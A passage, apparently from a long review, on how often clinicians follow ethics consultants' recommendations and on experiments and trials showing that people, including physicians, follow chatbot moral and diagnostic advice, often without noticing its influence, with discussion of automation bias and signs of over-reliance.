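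- La Puma and colleagues followed 51 requests at an American teaching hospital in 1986–87. The consultants recommended a do-not-resuscitate order in 13 cases, and physicians wrote it in 12.
- McClung and colleagues examined 20 consecutive consultations at a New York teaching hospital in the early 1990s. Staff followed the recommendations in every case but one, in which the patient died before the consultation was complete, though sometimes after a delay.
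- Meltzer and colleagues calculated the costs of 29 consultations at a suburban hospital in 1994. In three of them, the hospital would have saved money if the physician had accepted the consultant's recommendation, so physicians rejected at least three.
- Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 62 surgical intensive care patients in Taiwan to ethics consultation or usual care. In the consultation group, 85% of cases ended with one of the options that the consultant had called morally acceptable.
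- Löbbing and colleagues reviewed 259 consultations at a large German hospital between 2006 and 2015. Staff carried out the final recommendation in 89.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of ward.

These agreement rates are high, but most of the samples are small, and the studies don't all measure the same thing. In the Taiwanese trial, the consultant could approve several options, and choosing any of them counted as success, which is easier than following a single recommendation. For the usual care group, success meant that the family and medical team agreed on the goals of treatment, and only 24% did. The gap between 85% and 24% therefore doesn't measure how much the consultant's advice changed decisions.

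In the German study, between 90.8% and 96.5% of consultations ended with everyone present agreeing on the recommendation. Staff who then followed it were carrying out a plan they had just accepted and may have favored before the meeting. We therefore can't tell from the high agreement rate whether the ethics service influenced staff or they already agreed.

In some of the studies, researchers instead asked whether the ethics discussions had changed treatment, care plans or opinions, and the results are less impressive. Perkins and Saathoff surveyed physicians about 44 consultations in San Antonio in the mid-1980s. The physicians reported that 18 had changed the patient's treatment considerably, 16 slightly and 10 not at all. Most of the changes involved withholding life support that the physician had planned to give, but seven consultations led physicians to provide life support they hadn't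 planned. When Wocial and colleagues surveyed 115 professionals at a midwestern health system, only 32% said the plan of care had changed, while more than 80% felt the consultation had validated the team's approach. In a Norwegian study by Magelssen and colleagues, 21 of 52 participants disagreed that the committee's discussion had changed their opinion.

Self-reports like these can err in either direction, since people may forget what they originally thought or dislike admitting that someone changed their mind. Randomized trials avoid this by comparing patients who received a consultation with similar patients who didn't. The largest in the review, by Schneiderman and colleagues, enrolled 551 intensive care patients at seven American hospitals after conflicts over values had arisen in their cases. Among those who died in the hospital, patients in the consultation group spent fewer days in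 the hospital, in intensive care and on a ventilator. Overall mortality was about the same in both groups. A later trial with 384 patients found no comparable reduction when an ethicist was sent to people who had been in intensive care for at least five days, whether or not anyone had noticed an ethical problem.

So consultation can change what happens to patients, at least when there is a conflict to resolve. But the trials tested the whole service, including the meetings, the fact-finding and the time spent listening to families. They can't show how much of the effect came from the recommendation, or how much of the recommendation's effect came from its authority rather than its reasons.

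### What nurses see

Whether a recommendation seems decisive also depends on who is asked. In the University of California San Diego survey mentioned above, 92.6% of physicians believed that the team had acted on the consultant's recommendations, compared with 71.4% of advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants) and 73.2% of nurses. Only 81 physicians, 14 advanced practice providers and 41 nurses answered this question. The survey's overall response rates were also low, at about 10% for physicians and 5.5% for nurses, so the results may mostly reflect people with strong feelings about the service.

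The published table lists exactly the same figures for the question about recommendations and the question about whether the consultation was timely, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake. The error is more likely to be in the timeliness row, because a chi-squared test on these figures gives a p-value of 0.007, which is the value printed beside the question about recommendations.

Nurses' comments suggest two explanations for their doubts. One nurse wrote that "Ethics just rubberstamps for the doctors", and another that ethics was "powerless in the face of powerful surgeons". If consultants endorse whatever the surgeons have decided, the agreement rate will be close to 100%, but the consultants will have no influence. The rate will be low if consultants disagree and the surgeons ignore them. A nurse who sees the surgeon's plan go ahead unchanged may not be able to tell which has happened.

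The survey also suggests that some difficult cases never reach the consultant. Among people who had never requested a consultation, 16.9% of nurses and 2.7% of physicians said one reason was that the attending physician wouldn't agree. The cases these nurses had in mind likely include some in which a consultant would have opposed the attending physician, and their absence raises the agreement rate.

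### When recommendations don't settle the case

The lowest figure comes from *Unilateral do-not-attempt-resuscitation orders and ethics consultation* (1999), which covers 31 consultations at a large urban medical center where physicians wanted to withhold resuscitation without the agreement of the patient or family. The consultants supported withholding it in 25 cases, but a unilateral order followed in only seven of those, or 28%. Physicians appear to have mostly ignored the service.

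This is because the consultants did more than give a verdict. In 17 of the 31 cases, the ethics service organized a conference that resolved the disagreement, so no unilateral order was needed. The number of orders doesn't show which side gave way. The consultants had also supported something the physicians wanted permission to do, so a physician who decided not to do it wasn't rejecting their advice.

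An ethics team's support doesn't always lead a physician to act over a family's objection. Martin Smith of the Cleveland Clinic told Relias Media about a terminally ill patient whose physician proposed a do-not-resuscitate order, which the family opposed. After many hours of work, the ethics team supported writing the order without the family's consent, but the physician still chose not to. Perhaps the family's opposition mattered more to her than legal protection.

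Whether a recommendation settles a case also depends on the hospital. The sociologist Will Schupmann interviewed 31 clinical ethicists in 2021 for *We are not the ethics police* (2023), and Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* describes what they told him. Some received hundreds of requests a year, and clinicians, administrators and hospital attorneys deferred to them. Others received very few and struggled to get anyone to follow their recommendations. At some hospitals physicians tended to follow the risk managers or the family's instructions instead. At others the attorneys routinely brought in the ethicist when a physician asked for legal advice. Legal cover therefore strengthens the ethicist's recommendation only if physicians can't easily get it elsewhere. One respondent in San Diego gave "I consulted Risk Management instead" as the reason for never having called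 ethics.

Ethicists also hold back. One of Schupmann's ethicists considered taking a dispute to the chief medical officer but worried that the attending physician would stop requesting consultations. Elliott (2021), in *Why Clinical Ethicists Are Not Activists*, observes that clinical ethicists have little formal power and few job protections, which makes Agich's advice about appealing to the hierarchy risky to follow. Another of Schupmann's ethicists begins consultations by assuring the clinical team that physicians make the final decision. Describing the role as advisory helps the ethicist get a hearing and may make the eventual recommendation more influential.

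Schupmann's interviews give only the ethicists' side, but they make it unlikely that any single figure could describe how much authority ethics recommendations have. "Often decisive" seems to fit hospitals where lawyers and administrators support the ethicist, but not one where, as an ethicist told Schupmann, a department chair instructed clinicians never to call ethics. The agreement rate in that department could still be high, because the cases most likely to produce a disagreement would never reach the ethicist.

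## What experiments show about following AI moral advice

Researchers can test whether people follow moral advice by having a chatbot give them opposite recommendations about identical invented cases. No hospital would have its ethicists do this to physicians treating real patients. One team ran such a chatbot experiment three weeks after ChatGPT's release.

### Opposite advice on the trolley problem

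Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, first asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and changed only the wording of the question. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, so they had advice from ChatGPT itself on both sides.

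The researchers then recruited people in the United States through an online panel and gave each of them one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger. Before judging, each participant read one of ChatGPT's answers, chosen at random. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from a chatbot and attributed the same answers to "a moral advisor" for others.

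The advice changed judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger, 63% of participants said that pushing was right, compared with 25% when it advised against. Assuming nobody reacted against the advice, the advice and its arguments determined the answer for about 38 in every 100 people.

Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as almost the same whether or not people knew the adviser was a chatbot. That description seems too strong for the bridge dilemma, where the gap was 55 points for the supposed moral adviser. The difference between the two advisers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

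The researchers analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion, and it makes sense if the question is how advice affects people who take it in. But someone who didn't notice the advice can't have followed it, so the average effect on everyone who was shown it was presumably smaller.

### What people believed about their own independence

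When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. Most people could have been right that the advice hadn't affected them, because a gap of 38 points between two groups requires it to have changed only about 19 answers in 100, averaged across both groups.

The better evidence comes from using the replies to reconstruct what everyone would have said without advice. The reconstructed judgements still differed between the two groups in the direction of the advice, and in three of the four comparisons the effect was no smaller than in the original judgements. If people had known when the advice had changed their minds, the reconstructed judgements would have been about the same in both groups. Many of the people who had been swayed evidently thought they had reached their view by themselves.

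Participants had less confidence in each other than in themselves. Only 67% thought the others would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

A physician who says that a chatbot didn't influence her may therefore be mistaken, even if she is sincere. The same may be true of the hospital staff who told researchers that an ethics committee's discussion hadn't changed their opinion. People have difficulty correcting for an influence they haven't noticed, which is a problem for any arrangement that relies on the decider to discount bad advice.

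In seminar slides, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" and wrote that it is mostly AI that makes the decision. The trolley results don't support a claim that strong, because in the bridge dilemma about 62 people in 100 would apparently have given the same answer whichever way ChatGPT had advised them.

### Advice without reasons

In the first experiment, the arguments changed along with the recommendation, so people might have been responding to the arguments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They took two of the 2022 answers, one for the sacrifice and one against, and showed some participants the whole answer and others only the sentence containing the recommendation. All 1,269 people in the analysis judged the bridge version. The table gives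 the share who said that pushing the stranger was right.

| Supposed adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Removing the reasons made no significant difference for either adviser. The rows without reasons are close to the opposite-advice test, and they suggest that a sentence of unexplained advice from a chatbot determined the answer for about half the participants.

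The researchers' explanation, repeated in the published version, *Justification optional* (2026), is that a moral dilemma is unpleasant and any advice offers an easy way out. Participants who followed the advice rated identical text as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, when it included reasons), although they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people followed the advice first and then justified this by deciding that the argument was good, because they couldn't regard a chatbot as a moral authority.

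This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure distress or relief. People may also have expected little from a chatbot and been impressed by a competent paragraph, which would explain the ratings without any self-deception. Participants earning $1.25 for five minutes' work may not have found the dilemma unpleasant. They may have had no firm view and gone along with the only opinion on the page. The reason people follow advice matters for decisions like the one about the ventilator, because the physician and the wife should be more susceptible than these participants if people follow advice to escape a painful choice, and less susceptible if people follow it because they don't much care.

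### Everyday dilemmas

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, rather than dilemmas few people ask a chatbot about, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one of the study's scenarios, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants, all in the UK, rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

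In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable than the AI, and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous, but he was no more persuasive. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the study can't rule out a difference in persuasiveness of about eight points in either direction.

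Other evidence on labels is mixed. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though not on every decision. People who worried more about making mistakes were more susceptible to both kinds of advice, but trust in AI made no difference. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had actually written them. But people may also assume that a human wrote whatever they agree with. Together with the trolley results, this suggests that knowing the adviser is a machine reduces its influence slightly, if at all.

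The second study by Landes and colleagues tested whether a bad track record would make people less likely to follow an AI's advice. The 490 participants first judged a dilemma about either the laptop or a used car. They then put their own questions to a system called AdviceAI (GPT-4o with hidden instructions). It gave half of them useful answers and the rest useless ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Finally, everyone saw sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma and judged it again.

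On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful system at 38 and the absurd one at −33, yet the final advice moved both groups by about the same amount. The average change was 18.5 points, but this includes movement away from the advice as well as towards it. The coefficients of the published model imply a net movement towards the advice of about 18 points when it was selfish and 6 to 11 when it was generous. The generous advice probably had a smaller effect because most people seem to have leaned that way already.

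These participants had just seen strong evidence that the system was unreliable, and said they were less willing to follow it, but it influenced them just as much. This is a problem for the idea that people defer to advisers because they have found them reliable. On Raz's account, reliability would justify the deference.

There is a more flattering interpretation. A good argument is still good when it comes from a poor adviser, so participants may have judged the final advice on its merits, as Lackey recommends. The third study tested this with 663 people and only selfish advice, in three versions:

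- One gave good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for.
- Another gave no reasons and filled the space by restating the dilemma.
- The last gave absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

Recommendations without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Recommendations with good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging by the published averages, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points the other way, although the researchers hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer if nothing looks wrong.

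That fits the results, but so does another explanation. Everyone can see that $300 is more than $200, so the "good reasons" added little to what participants had already thought of. Even a bare recommendation to sell online might have prompted them to reconsider the value of the money for themselves, in which case they were responding to reasons after all. We can learn less from the experiment about advice that contains something new, such as the family doctor's recollection in the ventilator case.

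The effects were also modest. Across the versions with good reasons and with none, the average answer moved from 25 to 17 on a scale where 50 was fully generous and −50 fully selfish, so the average participant still favored keeping the promise to the uncle. If we treat the advice as a recommendation of −50, its weight was about 0.11. Advice had a much larger effect in the bridge dilemma, where it reversed the majority, but participants in the trolley experiments hadn't given a first answer that they might want to stand by.

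Participants again saw themselves as more independent than they were. Most said that the AI hadn't affected their answer and denied that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change it. Those who received good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, even though their answers hadn't shifted significantly more than those of people who received none.

### When explanations made a difference

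One recent experiment points the other way. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, in which people knowingly gave wrong answers to simple questions because everyone else in the room had. The researchers, who work at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, put 18 moral dilemmas to 165 people. A control group answered alone, and another group answered on a video call with six actors posing as participants. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice presented as an AI. For one group it gave only an answer, and for the other it added a sentence or two of justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that went against accepted moral norms.

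The researchers report that the AI with explanations produced about as much conformity as the actors did and much more than the AI without explanations, a standardized difference of 0.80, which is conventionally considered large. Participants answered aloud and then in writing. In the group with actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with only 2.6% for the AI that explained itself and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. Like the physician who withdrew the ventilator against his own judgement, people in the group with actors apparently said what the group wanted to hear, then wrote down what they thought.

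In interviews, people who had heard answers without explanations called the AI soulless or insufficiently trained, while those who had heard explanations described it as rational and well informed about ethics. One said the AI had made the issue clearer and given something of a hint, but that the decision had been entirely their own.

The main measure has a serious problem, however. It is the distance between a participant's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, and the researchers treat a short distance as high conformity. But they also say that the predicted answers came from the control group, and that the AI's answers contradicted the control group's. If both statements are accurate, a short distance would mean that people had resisted the AI. The description may just be badly worded, and the interviews do fit the researchers' interpretation. But the paper doesn't report how often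 people gave the AI's answer on the 12 dilemmas, which would have settled the matter.

If the result is real, several differences could explain it. The most obvious is that the AI repeatedly gave answers that most people consider wrong. In the laptop dilemma, either choice is defensible, so a bare recommendation raises no suspicion. A machine that repeatedly gives shocking answers looks broken unless it explains them. This would fit the idea that people defer to whatever seems good enough, since an explanation could make a strange answer acceptable. It fits the bridge experiment less well, because most people normally reject pushing the stranger, yet a bare recommendation to push was enough to sway participants. But they read only one piece of advice, so they had no pattern of odd answers to put them off.

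The AI's role also differed. ChatGPT and AdviceAI appeared as advisers, whereas the AI with the synthetic voice was supposedly doing the same task as the participant. Someone looking for guidance may accept an unexplained answer from an adviser, but has less reason to accept one from a fellow participant. The justifications also introduced principles that many participants probably hadn't considered, such as the doctrine of double effect (roughly, that a foreseen harm can be permissible even when intending the same harm would be wrong).

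The experiments by Krügel and Landes deserve more weight because the other study used an unclear measure and groups of only about 40. Still, it would be rash to conclude that reasons never matter. They may matter most when a recommendation looks wrong at first, which is also when the person deciding most needs to be able to resist it.

### Advice in real use

Participants in laboratory experiments don't have to live with their answers. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial closer to real decisions, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed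 a problem said they had followed the advice.

In the control group, 59.5% also said that they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, so much of what people reported was probably easy to do or already planned. The 75.6% is an agreement rate, and the trial didn't measure what people would have done without advice. But people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that they weren't all just carrying out existing plans.

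The researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution, much like the notice beneath a commercial chatbot's text box. Because everyone received the warning, the trial can't measure its effect, but most people still acted on the advice. They weren't noticeably more careful when the stakes were higher. More than 60% followed advice that an automated grader had rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

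People in the trial followed the advice most often for problems of moderate severity and least often, at 62%, for the most severe. This is weak evidence against the theory that people use advice mainly to escape difficult choices, since they should then have followed it most often when their problems were worst. The evidence is weak because severe problems may simply be harder to act on.

These figures are all self-reported, and participants may have wanted to please the researchers. Much of the advice was also practical rather than moral, though the two are hard to separate in real use. When Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sorted 37,657 conversations in which people sought guidance, more than three-quarters were mainly about health, careers, relationships or money. Ethics was a separate, smaller category. Someone who asks whether to move away from an aging parent would probably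 count under relationships or careers.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for people who hand over their value judgements to an AI. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation counted as moderate if the user regularly relied on the AI to decide what was right or wrong, and as severe if the user did so systematically, for example by saying that they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 210 was moderate and 1 in 2,100 was severe, which is roughly 7,000 and 700 conversations in the sample.

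These rates are low, but around 40% of the conversations were about software development, where few people ask for a moral verdict. The classification is also rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Users nearly always asked Claude for a verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely argued with the answer. Most often they wanted a judgement about someone in their lives, and Claude would call a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". Among the conversations that users chose to rate, these had higher approval than average.

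Sharma and colleagues found no case in their main sample in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become inauthentic. However, their method could detect such a case only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who adopts a chatbot's verdict and believes it is their own, as many participants in the trolley experiment seem to have done, would have no reason to report it. The researchers could therefore expect to find few or no cases even if they were common, and they warn against reading the result as reassurance.

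### How far the results carry over

Participants in the trolley and laptop experiments didn't have to act on their answers, and the answers had no real consequences for anyone. It's unclear which way this biases the results. People may follow advice more readily when nothing is at stake, or they may want it more when a real decision frightens them.

The experiments also relied mostly on members of the public, many recruited online. Physicians might defer less, because they have training, colleagues to ask, and often firm views about cases like those they've seen before. But Landes and colleagues think that people may defer more in bioethics, where the facts are complicated and the outcomes uncertain. Some research has moved towards professionals and more realistic settings. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found that advice shifted choices but that people often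 went back to their first preference after hearing an alternative. Wolff (2026) varied the realism of the dilemmas in a dissertation comparing AI with human advice.

The AI systems tested are also old. Krügel and colleagues report that by their second experiment, ChatGPT recognized the trolley problem and no longer took a side, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. Whether today's models would have more influence depends partly on the unresolved question of how much the reasons given with advice matter. If people are influenced mainly by the recommendation itself, better arguments will add little, and the old results may still hold. If arguments matter when a recommendation looks wrong, a more capable model could persuade people of things that ChatGPT couldn't in 2022.

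Finally, participants read the advice alone and didn't have to defend their answer to a superior or a lawyer. The trolley and laptop experiments therefore show how much a recommendation can influence people who, unlike hospital staff, have no duty to explain their decision, no note in the chart and no fear of a lawsuit.

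## Automation bias and confident answers where there is no answer key

A physician who asks a chatbot between two emergencies about the ventilator case has less time to weigh the answer than someone judging a trolley problem at home. There has long been concern that people in her position rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI is changing clinical reasoning. Others later documented it among clinicians using decision-support software.

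### Following wrong outputs and missing what the machine leaves out

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alert makes an error of commission, acting on a wrong output. Missing a real fire because no alert appeared is an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. It cites evidence of both errors from older studies of aviation and other monitoring tasks, in which the automated systems didn't use AI.

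A chatbot could cause either error in the ventilator case. The physician might withdraw treatment on a bad recommendation, or she might never ask the night nurse what the man used to say about ventilators, because the chatbot's answer didn't mention nurses. The omission is probably harder to catch in ethics than in a cockpit. A pilot has other instruments that would show the fire, but the physician has nothing similar to check a list of moral considerations against, and a well-written list looks complete.

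Researchers have proposed several causes. Checking takes effort, and Bengio and colleagues report that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. People may also believe that the machine is more objective or more capable than they are. Someone who has to watch several things at once tends to neglect the one that usually works. Heavy workload can also contribute, but Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that overloaded people sometimes accept whatever the AI recommends and sometimes stop using it, and that nobody yet knows why they do one rather than the other.

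The largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe supports the first two explanations. Its 2,784 participants labeled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favorable attitude towards AI. The finding about attitudes is only a correlation, since researchers can't assign attitudes at random. The finding about effort may not involve mistaken beliefs, because a participant could have seen the mistake and decided it wasn't worth fixing. The physician who complied with a recommendation rather than write an explanation in the chart made a similar choice.

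People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. If that carries over to ethics, moral advice should produce more automation bias than a diagnosis does, because no test can refute a moral verdict the way a scan or a biopsy can refute a diagnosis. People may doubt that a machine has any special insight into right and wrong, which could weaken this effect. However, participants in the trolley experiments still followed ChatGPT's advice, even though they gave it less moral authority than a human adviser.

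### Physicians who received faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

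The gap is an average over all six patients. If both groups did equally well on the three without planted errors, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The physicians didn't have to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read it was therefore probably larger.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* treats as the clearest estimate, produced an even bigger difference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the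 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Both comparisons set good advice against bad advice, which may make bad advice look more harmful than it is. Some of the difference could come from losing the benefit of a correct suggestion, and some of the radiologists might have made the same mistakes alone. Comparisons with unaided performance are more useful here. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

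Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how many mistakes physicians would have made without AI advice. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations with the display and 38.8% without it. So roughly two-thirds of the matches that look like physicians following bad advice would have happened without the advice. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, though the team published its data and code.

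The assistant also helped physicians, who included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. In medicine, then, one can ask whether the advice does more good than harm, and it often does. It is hard even to say what would count as doing more good in ethics.

### Experts doing their own work

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the task. Of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not, though these counts are approximate because their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three tested experts on realistic versions of their own work and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also tested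 experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

A recent trial in pathology fits this pattern. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases with and without an AI system's predictions. Of the 5,264 predictions displayed, 120 were wrong, and the researchers counted only 12 cases in which adopting a wrong prediction did clear harm. Experts may even rely too little on algorithms. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on "algorithm aversion" find that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

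These results make it unlikely that physicians generally accept whatever a machine tells them. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced did far worse when given wrong suggestions. Motivation could explain some of the difference, since no patient's health depended on their answers.

Expertise also helps more when the expert can check the answer independently. A pathologist can compare the prediction with the slide in front of her. The physician in the ventilator case asked for help because she had looked at everything available and still didn't know what to do. Her expertise protects her from a false claim about ventilators, but she may have no more practice than the daughter at deciding how much an old remark should count against a wife's wishes.

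### Signs of over-reliance without an agreed answer

The medical studies all counted people as over-relying when they followed wrong advice. Nobody can score the ventilator case that way. A panel of ethicists could vote on it, but disagreeing with the majority wouldn't in itself make a physician wrong. Researchers therefore need other signs that someone gave advice more weight than it deserved.

Suppose the chatbot recommends withdrawing the ventilator. It mentions the man's remarks to his daughter, suggests that grief is clouding his wife's judgement, and adds that nobody who is still unresponsive three weeks after a stroke regains consciousness. The physician withdraws treatment. A researcher could look for at least four things.

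One test for automation bias is whether the person deciding would have followed the opposite advice. The trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues applied this test to groups of people. Models often give different advice about medical ethics, so hospitals could apply the same test by comparing physicians who received conflicting recommendations about similar cases.

Another sign is indifference to the quality of the reasons. The researcher could replace the man's remarks with a much weaker reason, such as his age, and see whether the physician follows the recommendation just as readily. Participants in the laptop experiments by Landes and colleagues were similarly indifferent to the AI's earlier record of absurd advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists diagnoses from GPT-4,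 some of them wrong. When the model offered a single wrong diagnosis, the radiologists followed it in 25.0% of assessments if the explanation was correct and in 30.6% if the explanation was wrong too, so errors in the explanation evidently didn't put them off. Still, a physician who ignores the chatbot's reasons may have better ones of her own, so the researcher would also have to ask her why she agreed.

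The researcher could also watch what she does between reading the answer and writing the order. If she would normally have called the family doctor and spoken to the night nurse, and now does neither, the advice has replaced part of her inquiry. This is the moral version of an error of omission. Ziadeh and Knoche describe the same behavior in people searching through images and documents, who may tire and look only at what the AI has highlighted. The researcher would need to compare her with physicians who received no advice, because some of them would not have called anyone either. A physician who had already spoken to everyone would have no reason to do it again.

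The last sign is a factual mistake within the moral question, and this part of the question has an answer key. The chatbot's claim about strokes is false. Some patients regain consciousness after three weeks, and a neurologist could have told the physician so. If she repeats the claim to the wife, she has relied on the chatbot for something she could have checked. The medical trials are directly relevant to this kind of mistake. If faulty advice can mislead a physician about a diagnosis, it can presumably also mislead her about a prognosis, and her moral conclusion may depend on that prognosis.

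This makes factual error the easiest of the four signs to measure, but the physician could check every fact and still let the chatbot decide how much the wife's wishes matter. Studies that planted false facts in moral advice would not detect that kind of deference.

### Confidence, fluency and reasons that sound like one's own

Chatbots write well about almost anything, including questions on which thoughtful people disagree. Their confident prose may make an answer seem better supported than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but notes that none of the clinical studies it identified had tested it directly. There is better evidence about features that make an answer look well supported.

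Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with cited sources and let them revise. The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support in the sources, but in 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported the AI.

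These numbers are small, and the study didn't control which physicians found the sources convincing, so those already inclined to believe the AI may have read its sources more generously. Even so, the result should worry anyone who expects citations to make AI advice safer. The citations did help physicians accept correct answers, with 76.9% switching when they saw support and 34.0% when they didn't. But the physicians apparently couldn't tell reliably when a relevant-looking source failed to settle the question. Moral advice leaves even more room for this mistake. A chatbot could cite a real professional guideline on respecting patients' wishes, and the physician might take it as support for withdrawal, although the guideline doesn't say whether a remark over dinner counts as a wish.

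Explanations have mixed effects. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't solve the problem. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, however, radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers think the steps helped radiologists spot errors. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned in steps, which may account for part of the benefit, but the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

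Another group saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. When the first was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time, far more often than those who had seen a single wrong answer. The model made more mistakes in this format, and some of those may have been mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. A list of alternatives might express uncertainty and encourage independent thought, but it can also look like evidence that the adviser has already considered them. A chatbot that sets out "both sides" of the ventilator case before recommending withdrawal might have the same effect on the physician.

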